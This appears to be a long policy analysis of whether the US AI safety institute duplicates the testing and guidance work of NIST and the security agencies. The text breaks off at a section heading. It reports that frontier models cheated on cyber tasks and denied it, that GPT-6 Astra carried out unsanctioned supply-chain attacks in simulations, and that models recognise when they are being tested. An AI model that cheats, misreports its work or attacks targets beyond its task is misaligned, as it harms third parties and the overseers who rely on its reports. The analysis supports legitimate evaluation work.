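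Kimi K3 also tried to write code to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The institutes published these results a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights.

Such tests go out of date quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but both newer Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

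GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article also reports that the simulation had no security team and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). In this case the institute supplied a measurement and the security agency turned it into advice, which is closer to dividing the work than duplicating it.

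Good automated testing costs more than the $50 price of a single attempt suggests. Models do better when testers let them work for longer, and UK AISI has found that limits on computing power change both the scores and how fast models appear to improve. A tester with a small budget can therefore mistake a capable model for a weak one. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the model could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in each attempt at "The Last Ones".

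Testers also have to check how a model got its answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI looked for cheating by five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. Staff therefore have to examine logs as well as scores, and the institute has built software to help them. The field has few agreed rules for this work. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". An older agency that took on the work in 2023 would have had no established procedures to follow.

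### Tests for loss of control

Some tests check whether a model will cause harm that nobody asked for. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. Several AI systems had recently done this in real incidents. The institute used other language models to simulate the whole setting, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real computer, and it turned off the classifiers that would normally block such actions. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.

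A model may behave differently in a simulation than in real use if it can tell that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Designing tests that account for this requires AI researchers more than experts on weapons or networks. Of the risks the institutes test for, loss of control probably has the least in common with what older agencies were already doing.

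### Experts and novices

Automatic scoring works badly for open-ended questions, such as those about a failed laboratory procedure, so SecureBio had its virologists question GPT-6.2 Astra by hand to see how much it knew and how willing it was to answer risky questions. Few people can judge the model's answers. On a written test of practical virology, an early version scored about 61 percent, compared with a baseline of 21.6 percent for human experts.

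Researchers run "uplift" studies because a high score does not prove that a model would help a beginner. In these studies, some novices work with an AI model and others have only the internet. Scale AI ran one with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, using computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI consistently did better than those without it, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The tasks did not involve a wet laboratory, where novices might still fail because they lack practical skill.

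Uplift studies need volunteers, a comparison group and ethical supervision, which a tester would struggle to fit into the three weeks that SecureBio had. Such studies are also new to government. The US institute is still consulting on draft guidance for measuring uplift, and comments are due by 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

DualChem is a quicker substitute. Its questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The models Scale tested answered about half of them correctly on average. The researchers had expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but FedScoop reported that they found no such pattern. The benchmark measures which questions models can and will answer, so it gives only indirect evidence of how much a novice could do with the answers.

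DualChem also took a long time to make. Scale and the US institute announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark, their first together, 20 months later. An older agency with excellent chemists would have faced much of the same work, because it too would have needed questions no model had seen.

### Testing the safeguards

Testing a model's safeguards requires people who specialise in getting past them. The testers also need versions of the model with different levels of protection, so they can see which layer failed.

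UK AISI has the longest public record of this testing. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and found ways round the safeguards of every one, according to MLex, a news service on regulation, though finding them took its testers 40 times as long as it once had. Two months later it announced an automated technique that worked against even the best-defended systems. It has also tested the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

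Publishing a working attack would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Security researchers have long had this problem with software flaws, and they usually tell the maker privately before they publish. UK AISI worked with NCSC in 2025 on how far that practice suits AI safeguards, so the older agency again contributed something the new field could adapt.

### Feedback to the developer

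Testing a model before release is more useful than testing it afterwards only if the developer can still act on the results, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the outer classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request because of their own training. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1 percent. SecureBio reported this in its preliminary findings, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time.

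The public versions had blocked these requests throughout, so the change repaired a backup safeguard. Even so, a private group with no government powers found a weakness and got it fixed in under three weeks.

Government testers give feedback in a similar way. Experts from several US agencies pass on their comments through the taskforce that the US institute chairs. The public learns of the results mainly through system cards, which developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how well people can monitor it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports misaligned behaviour that UK AISI found.

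A credit to an outside tester in a system card does not show that the developer would otherwise have missed the problem, or how much the developer changed in response. For example, OpenAI reported that it adjusted how its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to attack, but its own staff could have noticed this as easily as an outside tester.

A worrying result does not stop a release either. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, but released the model with stronger safeguards. UK AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks later.

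### How much of the record is public

By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The public knows little about most of these evaluations. The model assessments it has published since 2025 mainly cover Chinese systems that were already available: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, then GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

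In the United States, the institute's tests and those of the security agencies are both largely secret, so it is hard to check either the strong version of the duplication argument or the claim that the institute's work was unique.

The British record is easier to judge because UK AISI publishes results on American frontier models by name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in areas that matter for national security and public safety.

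### What private evaluators also do

Private organisations now carry out most of these tests too. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills and reached much the same conclusion as UK AISI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for Astra on the easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. The gap between the two models was even larger on UK AISI's range, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

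In biology, SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can rebuild a specialised biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it, and UK AISI published a study of nearly the same question in October 2026. For loss of control, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on work by Apollo Research, a private evaluator, next to the one on UK AISI. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well models carry out long tasks without human help. These groups' methods and users resemble the institutes' more closely than those of a weapons laboratory or a consumer-protection authority do, so the question of duplication applies to them as well as to government agencies.

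Private evaluators can only partly substitute for a government institute. A private evaluator normally has no access to secret intelligence about attackers and cannot convene several agencies for classified discussions. It may also depend on developers for future work, although SecureBio said it kept control of its methods and took only suggestions from OpenAI. Governments also need advice from people who answer to them. The head of policy at Scale, which sells testing, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

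Government testers have a larger advantage in some functions than in others, and an agency could perform some of the functions below without the rest.

| Function | What the tester needs | Private evaluators that do it | What a government tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | An agreement, secure computers and staff ready to start | SecureBio and others, by invitation | One contact point for several agencies, and classified facilities |
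| Cyber tests | Realistic networks, large computing budgets and people to check the logs | Irregular | Advice from security agencies on real attacks and defences |
| Biological and chemical tests | Scientists, unpublished questions and sometimes volunteers | SecureBio, Scale AI | Secret knowledge of weapons, which helps in choosing what to test |
| Loss-of-control tests | AI researchers and safe simulations | Apollo Research, METR | Little secret knowledge, but a direct route to officials |
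| Safeguard tests | Skilled attackers and versions with different levels of protection | SecureBio | A confidential channel for findings too sensitive to publish |
| Public reporting | Freedom to publish, from the developer and from ministers | SecureBio, Irregular | Official comparisons, including of foreign models, which ministers can also stop |

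## How far the US institute repeated NIST's own AI work

The argument that the US institute duplicates existing work looks strongest when the institute is compared with NIST, the agency that hosts it. NIST was already advising companies on AI risks and testing some kinds of AI before the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023.

### The 2023 framework

In 2020 Congress told NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), came out ten months before the institute. It is for organisations in any industry that design, develop or use AI, and nobody has to follow it. NIST divides the work into four functions. A bank that wants AI to screen loan applications might carry them out like this:

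- Govern: the bank decides who is responsible for its AI systems, keeps a list of them and makes rules for retiring them.
- Map: it works out what the tool is for, whom it could harm and how badly, and whether to use AI for the job at all.
- Measure: it tests the tool before using it and regularly afterwards, for instance for errors and unfair treatment.
- Manage: it acts on the results by adjusting the tool, limiting the damage or taking the tool out of use.

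The framework includes testing, but the bank runs the tests. NIST does not specify which test to run or what score is good enough, because each organisation decides for itself how much risk to accept. NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) treats the framework as a process and management standard, which covers how an organisation runs itself. Fort thought more work was needed on measurement and product-testing standards, which cover how to examine the product. NIST had told companies to measure their AI before there were agreed ways to do it, and a 2024 NIST plan, which Fort cites, listed shared testing practices among the urgent topics for new standards.

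### What the Generative AI Profile added

NIST followed the framework in July 2024 with the Generative AI Profile, published under the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile applies the framework's four functions to AI that produces text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, including invented facts, loss of privacy, harmful bias and help with weapons or hacking. Tech Policy Press counted more than 200 suggested actions in the profile (*Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

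The Profile is much closer to the institute's subject than the 2023 framework is. NIST noted reports that language models could already find some software flaws and write code to exploit them. It recommended that companies prepare a test plan before developing highly capable models, and bring in national security professionals where a system might raise weapons risks. It also advised them to plan how to halt a system whose risks were unacceptable.

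The institute was already eight months old when the Profile appeared, so only the 2023 framework counts as earlier work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked separately for the Profile and for guidelines on testing the most powerful models. A year later, a presidential memorandum explicitly assigned the testing guidelines to the institute. The White House therefore wanted two sets of guidance from NIST.

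The Profile does lend some support to the weaker version of the duplication argument. Its contact office is in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which suggests that an ordinary part of the agency could have written guidance on weapons risks.

### The laboratories' own tests

The Information Technology Laboratory also runs evaluations. Its newest evaluation programme tests models that developers volunteer, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST (2026) announced the programme on 27 July 2026 and put its Technology Test and Evaluation Division in charge.

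An outside group, such as a genomics laboratory, gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment so that no developer can train a model on the answers. The first three tasks test how well models interpret images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. The programme began with these three tasks and results from one model, but NIST wants to expand it to hundreds of tasks.

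This resembles some of the US institute's work. The institute also uses private questions and publishes comparisons of named models, and its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro included the natural sciences. NIST's web page *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* lists the new platform next to the institute's assessment of Kimi K3. If the platform grows, it could eventually take over the institute's general benchmarks. But the institute published such comparisons first, so the older office would be repeating the institute's work.

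The platform would need a different design to test unreleased models for dangerous skills. It takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, which would not suit a developer about to release one. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a category for sensitive but not secret material. NIST also publishes the results, and publishing a working method of getting past a model's safeguards would be unwise. None of the platform's first three tasks concerns weapons or hacking.

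### The institute's guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's main guidance for companies, the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is about deliberate misuse. It sets seven objectives. A developer should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards and disclose these practices.

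The draft is mainly for the companies that build models from scratch, because they know most about a model and control its first release. It also describes steps for others, such as cloud providers that store models and app stores that distribute products built on them. The institute told readers to consider the objectives together with the 2023 framework and the Profile, so it knew the documents overlapped.

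The institute's newer drafts, on automated benchmarks and on measuring how much a model helps a novice, are about how to run a test and have less in common with the framework.

### Biological misuse in both sets of documents

While mapping possible harms under the 2023 framework, a company would have to recognize for itself that the model it is training might help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The Profile and the misuse guidance both name this danger and recommend many of the same steps.

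| Step | Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | Misuse guidance, January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Lists help with biological weapons among twelve risks | Covers biological weapons and asks how much risk the model adds |
| Plan | Write a test plan before developing a highly capable model | Plan how to manage the risk of misuse |
| Test | Use internal and external evaluations, before release and afterwards | Measure the risk of each release, with an appendix on designing test tasks |
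| Prevent harmful answers | Check how the model handles requests about weapons, and look for ways round its safeguards | Reduce the risk before release, with an appendix of example methods |
| Prevent theft | Assess threats that include theft of the model's weights | Protect the model from unauthorised access, with the help of cloud providers |
| Follow up | Set rules for reporting and reviewing incidents | Monitor misuse, respond to it and disclose risk practices |

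A company that had already followed the Profile would find few new topics in the misuse guidance, but more detail. The Profile discusses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in less than a page, while the misuse guidance has a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse alone.

The two documents also treat future models differently. In the Profile, NIST reported research finding that language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine. The Profile covered only risks for which evidence already existed and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The institute's document included harms that future models might make possible. This difference became important as models improved and, as Scale AI's study suggested, began to help novices.

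The misuse guidance also explains why a biological test can mislead. A model may help with only some of the tasks an attacker must complete, and the attacker may still lack equipment, materials or practical skill. A fully realistic test could be dangerous, so testers use substitutes, but a good score on a substitute may not predict success in a real laboratory. The Profile also says that attackers may lack equipment and skill, and warns in general terms that laboratory tests may not predict real use.

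In GAO's terms, this part of the institute's work was at least close to duplication, because two offices of one agency were giving voluntary advice about the same danger to some of the same companies. The overlap also made extra work for outside experts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) commented on a draft of the Profile, including its weapons category, and nine months later sent NIST more comments, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). One document with a long technical appendix could probably have replaced the two.

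### Advice for firms and tests of a model

A company could follow both documents fully and still not know whether its model was dangerous. To find out, someone has to question the model, check its answers and judge what a beginner could do with them. The US institute does this under its agreements with developers. NIST can write its advice once for thousands of companies, but a test result applies to one model and may be out of date within months.

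The Profile creates work for a body like the institute. It recommends external evaluations, which someone outside the company must be able to carry out. The company may also struggle to find the national security professionals it is supposed to involve. According to the misuse guidance, developers may lack the expertise to assess biological or chemical risks because people with the relevant information guard it closely. The institute can bring such people in through the taskforce it chairs.

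Outside comments on the guidance show how much it depended on better testing. The Center for Data Innovation praised the first draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but asked for a way to report misuse after release. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to recognise how poorly anyone could measure misuse, and suggested labelling the recommended practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In the second draft, the institute conceded that some of the objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. The institute could try out methods on real models and then write them down, whereas a body that only wrote advice would have had to wait for others to develop them.

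### The case for keeping NIST neutral

Some critics think NIST should stay out of such testing even if nobody else in the agency does it. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, argues that companies and other countries adopt NIST's standards because they trust it to keep politics out of science. Once the agency judges particular AI systems, people with a stake in the result have a reason to pressure it. If they succeed, or even seem to, trust in the rest of NIST's work suffers too.

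McBride thought this had begun. In March 2024 VentureBeat, a technology news site, cited anonymous sources who said NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to the effective altruism movement would compromise the institute's objectivity. This evidence is thin because the sources are unnamed and the complaint was about an appointment, not a distorted test. McBride also accepted that NIST was probably a good home for the institute, so the essay is more a warning about politics than a case for closing the institute.

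Michael Kratsios made a similar criticism from inside the government in July 2025, in his speech accusing the Biden administration of hijacking NIST. FedScoop reported that he objected in particular to "x-risk evals", or tests for threats to humanity's existence, and wanted NIST "to go back to basics". For him, the basics included defining what a good evaluation looks like.

One reply is that measuring a model is measurement science. NIST would struggle to define a good test without trying tests on models, just as it could not write a reliable weighing method without using scales. Fort argues similarly that UK AISI's evaluations give it scientific insights useful for setting standards. NIST also tests named products in its facial recognition programme and now on the July 2026 platform. Few people regard its facial recognition rankings as a departure from its mission.

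That reply works better for some tests than for others. A facial recognition algorithm either matches the right two photographs or it doesn't. A tester who asks whether a model makes a biological attack more likely has to make assumptions about the attacker's skills, equipment and other sources of help, and reasonable experts can disagree about them. Deciding whether the resulting risk is too high is a political judgment, which the institute can leave to others. But the institute still chooses which dangers to test for, and Kratsios objected to that choice in his remark about "x-risk".

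Kratsios's own office had led work on the AI Action Plan, which the White House released the day before the speech. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan gave the institute the lead in evaluating whether frontier models threatened national security. The institute kept testing after the speech. Kratsios may have objected only to tests for more speculative dangers, or the administration may not have settled its view.

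The Action Plan also suggests that politicians can influence NIST's work whether or not it involves testing models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a library of AI policy documents, includes an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Risk Management Framework, which predates the institute and involves no testing. Another instruction, which did involve testing, told the institute to study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results. Both instructions came from elected officials with political aims.

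McBride's worry is still partly justified. Officials would rarely have reason to suppress a general guide to risk, but they might want to suppress an unfavourable report on an American company's new model, and the administration did stop the institute from publishing its own assessments. This supports giving the testers some protection from ministers, wherever they work. Moving them to another part of NIST would not protect them, since the same commerce secretary would still be in charge.

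### What folding in the institute would have changed

The Abundance Institute proposed returning the US institute to NIST's general structure, but the effect would have depended on what moved with it. The House Science Committee lists six tasks that Howard Lutnick gave the institute in 2025. Only the work on guidelines and standards clearly overlaps with the framework and the Profile. The institute's evaluations of American and rival systems now also overlap with the July 2026 platform, but only in their general benchmarks.

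If NIST had moved the institute's staff, agreements and all six tasks into its Information Technology Laboratory, the government would have lost little besides the name. Developers might have cared about having a new contact office, and the director might have had less influence in Washington, but the same people could have run the same tests. The June 2025 renaming partly supports this view, since the Commerce Department continued much of the work under the new name.

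Folding the institute into the rest of NIST and then limiting NIST to standards, as Kratsios seemed to want, would have ended the institute's testing of unreleased frontier models for help with weapons or hacking. No other part of NIST had agreements to do this testing, and the July 2026 platform would have needed new rules on secrecy and speed to take it over. Companies would still have had the Profile's advice to seek outside evaluations, but one fewer evaluator to ask.

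The guidance would have been easier to combine. NIST could have made the institute's work on misuse a technical supplement to the Profile, with one consultation and one set of terms, without moving any of the testers. The House bill's ban on "unnecessary duplication" with NIST's other AI work would push the institute's director toward combining the guidance.

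## Which US security agencies already tested AI models

No other part of NIST tested whether frontier models could help with weapons or hacking, but several security agencies had worked on those dangers for decades. The strong version of the duplication argument holds only if at least one of them was testing such models before the US institute began in November 2023.

Much of these agencies' work is secret, so the public record may understate what they did. From what is public, they depended on developers' cooperation, as the institute did. President Biden gave several of them testing duties in October 2024 through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The testing was voluntary for developers, and no agency gained a right to demand a model.

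### The National Security Agency

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, announced an AI Security Center about five weeks before the institute was announced. Its outgoing director, General Paul Nakasone, made the announcement on 28 September 2023, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

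But the center's main purpose was to protect AI systems, not to measure what people could do with them. Nakasone defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. Legislative text in the AGORA library calls for the center to provide guidance on defending against people who try to manipulate an AI system or extract information about it.

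If the military used a language model to sort intercepted messages, the center would worry that a foreign spy could tamper with the model so that it overlooked certain messages. The institute would ask whether the same model could help a criminal break into a hospital. Testers in both jobs attack models to find weaknesses, so they need some of the same skills. Nakasone's definition is also broad enough to include some harmful behaviour by the model itself.

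The NSA was first explicitly told to test frontier models a year later. Biden gave the agency 120 days, until late February 2025, to develop the ability to run rapid, classified tests of whether AI models could speed up offensive cyber operations. It was to work through the center and coordinate with the institute. The instruction strongly suggests that the NSA wasn't already running such tests routinely, though it may have run smaller ones. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't tell whether the agency met the deadline or which models it examined.

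The government has also used a frontier model against its own networks. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. The exercise used the model to test the networks. Officials would have learned something about the model's skill, but they would have needed a standard set of tasks to compare it with other models.

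The weaker version of the duplication argument is more convincing for the NSA. The agency employed people who understood real attacks and had clearance to discuss them, and its new center was already responsible for studying weaknesses in AI. The NSA would still have needed agreements with developers and a set of tests, but on hacking it had a better start than a new office in a civilian agency.

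### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

The Energy Department is the clearest case of an existing agency testing a frontier model in its own specialty. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them. The department can also draw on 17 national laboratories, according to its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

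Nuclear risk is unusually hard for a company to test because much of what a bomb-maker would need to know is classified, so a developer's own staff may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's answer is dangerously accurate or nonsense. Anthropic said it turned to NNSA in April 2024 because the information is sensitive.

NNSA's specialists began by "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it reveal information useful for a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot would run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

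NNSA started testing five months after the government announced the institute and four months before the institute signed its first agreements with developers. The older agency's experts were therefore testing a frontier model while the institute was still negotiating access. This was not pre-deployment testing, because Anthropic had already released the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to the public.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier to flag conversations with Claude in which someone seemed to be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate such conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff see it and turn it into the classifier.

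Testing the classifier was awkward because Anthropic had to protect its users' chats and NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran these through the classifier and NNSA checked the labels. They repeated the cycle to make the classifier more precise.

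Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. In the test, it caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, the test could easily miss a false-alarm rate of one or two percent, which would matter in real use because nearly all conversations are harmless.

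In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were related to news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them as harmless. The classifier also flagged alarming prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running.

This work did not duplicate the institute's, because Biden's memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's tests and gave that testing to the Energy Department. It is better evidence for the weaker version of the duplication argument, since an older agency got access to a model, tested it and helped improve its safeguards without a new institute. A critic could reasonably ask why other expert agencies could not have done the same.

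One answer is that the project was narrow and slow. It covered one company and one kind of risk, and the partners spent a year on red teaming before they started on the classifier. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, not the technology. A tester with three weeks before a release would need a quicker process. In his memorandum, Biden told the Energy Department to develop one, with automated tests, arrangements for moving companies' models into its facilities and a first evaluation within 30 days after NNSA received a model. Those instructions suggest that the project had not yet produced a process that NNSA could repeat quickly.

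### Homeland Security and its cyber agency

Biden's plan gave the Department of Homeland Security a supporting role. The department was to supply information about chemical and biological threats, help judge whether proposed classified tests were feasible, and help interpret the results. This work required people who understood attackers, but not necessarily the department's own way of testing a model.

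The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and private companies, such as power and water suppliers, defend their computers. Biden told CISA to continue working to apply the institute's guidance. If the institute worked out how to limit what an AI agent can do, for example, CISA could help a water company apply the advice to the software that controls its pumps. CISA was also to join the NSA and the FBI in publishing guidance, where appropriate, on known weaknesses in AI systems. These tasks involved using the institute's work more than competing with it.

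The Trump administration kept to this pattern in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the AGORA copy of the plan, Homeland Security would lead a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats, in collaboration with the institute. CISA would also revise its instructions for handling cyber incidents so that security officers consult the institute where appropriate.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave CISA an explicit duty to help benchmark frontier models. CISA and its parent department may have tested models on their own before then, and both had joined the institute's taskforce. But their main tasks in the memorandum and the Action Plan were to advise other testers and help companies protect themselves.

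### The Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has to test AI because it buys so much of it. An officer choosing a model to summarise field reports needs to know whether the summaries are accurate and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Biden's memorandum made such tests the responsibility of the agency that planned to use the system, not the institute. The department and the institute could therefore test the same model, perhaps even with the same benchmark, for different reasons.

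A customer of that size has some power over developers. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use in lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. That is a heavy penalty, but it concerns the terms of a sale and gives the Pentagon no right to inspect a model it does not want to buy.

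The department also had researchers who could work on frontier models. The Action Plan asked the department's research agency, DARPA, to lead a programme on how models arrive at their answers, how to control AI systems and how to make them resist attack. DARPA was to collaborate with the institute and the National Science Foundation. The assignment came 20 months after the institute was announced and was to develop techniques, not to test each new model before release.

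### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

Biden's memorandum put the US institute in charge of unclassified testing before release. It also made the institute the main contact for developers, so that a company would not have to deal with each agency separately. Agencies with secret knowledge would run classified tests to complement the institute's. The memorandum's public text divided the subjects as follows.

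| Subject of the test | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | US institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | US institute | No single lead; the Energy Department to start a pilot |
| System autonomy, or what a model might do by itself | US institute | Nobody named |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | US institute, as appropriate | Nobody named |
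| AI that an agency may use for national security | That agency | That agency |

Two agencies came closest to doing the same work on hacking, where the institute and the NSA would both assess whether a model made attacks easier. If either found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer. Biden had planned what GAO calls an overlap.

He also guarded against duplication by requiring every agency that conducted or paid for AI safety tests to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute could then see what others had tested before planning more tests of its own.

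### What changed in June 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text mentions neither the Commerce Department nor the institute. It directs the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also calls for plans for an AI test range, and for partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red-team exercises.

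The new memorandum mostly concerns AI that the security agencies use, and Biden had already left the testing of such systems to them. It does not assign anyone the unclassified testing of models meant for the public, which the institute continued under its agreements with developers and the commerce secretary's instructions. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is therefore only partly right to contrast Biden's use of NIST with a new approach that "brings testing in-house". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in the policy for national security agencies.

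The Energy Department had already kept its lead on nuclear risk through one change in policy wording. The Action Plan put the institute in charge of evaluating national security risks, working with agencies that had expertise in nuclear and other weapons. It did not repeat Biden's exception for nuclear risk. A month later, Anthropic and NNSA presented their classifier. NIST's current description of the institute still lists hacking, biology and chemistry but not nuclear weapons.

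Biden's 30-day rule for sharing test results is no longer in force. In his memorandum, Trump asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", a weaker instruction that does not mention test results. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain more. Without a similar rule, two agencies could more easily run the same test unknowingly.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

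The institute also chairs a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), partly so that agencies can plan their work together and avoid repeating each other's. NIST announced it on 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden's memorandum, to put the policy into practice. Besides the security agencies, its first members included the Defense Department's chief AI office and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had more than ten member agencies.

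The members agreed to lend their expertise and equipment, develop new tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. For example, they could divide up a test of biological risk that each would struggle to run alone. Scientists from the National Institutes of Health could write the questions, a national laboratory could run the model on secure computers, and the institute could use its agreement with the developer to get the model before release.

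The membership list includes more than ten agencies working on the same broad need, which may well be fragmentation in GAO's sense. But the list doesn't show that any two of them ran the same test for the same users. Members who compare their plans are also more likely to notice when two of them are about to build the same benchmark.

Whether the taskforce prevents duplication depends on how its members use it, because the institute can chair meetings but has no evident power to stop another agency from running its own test. The best evidence that it prevents duplication would be a joint test that replaced several separate ones. The taskforce's growth is weaker evidence. It suggests that agencies find the taskforce worth attending, but an agency might join mainly to see what the others are doing.

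### GAO's test of four public chatbots

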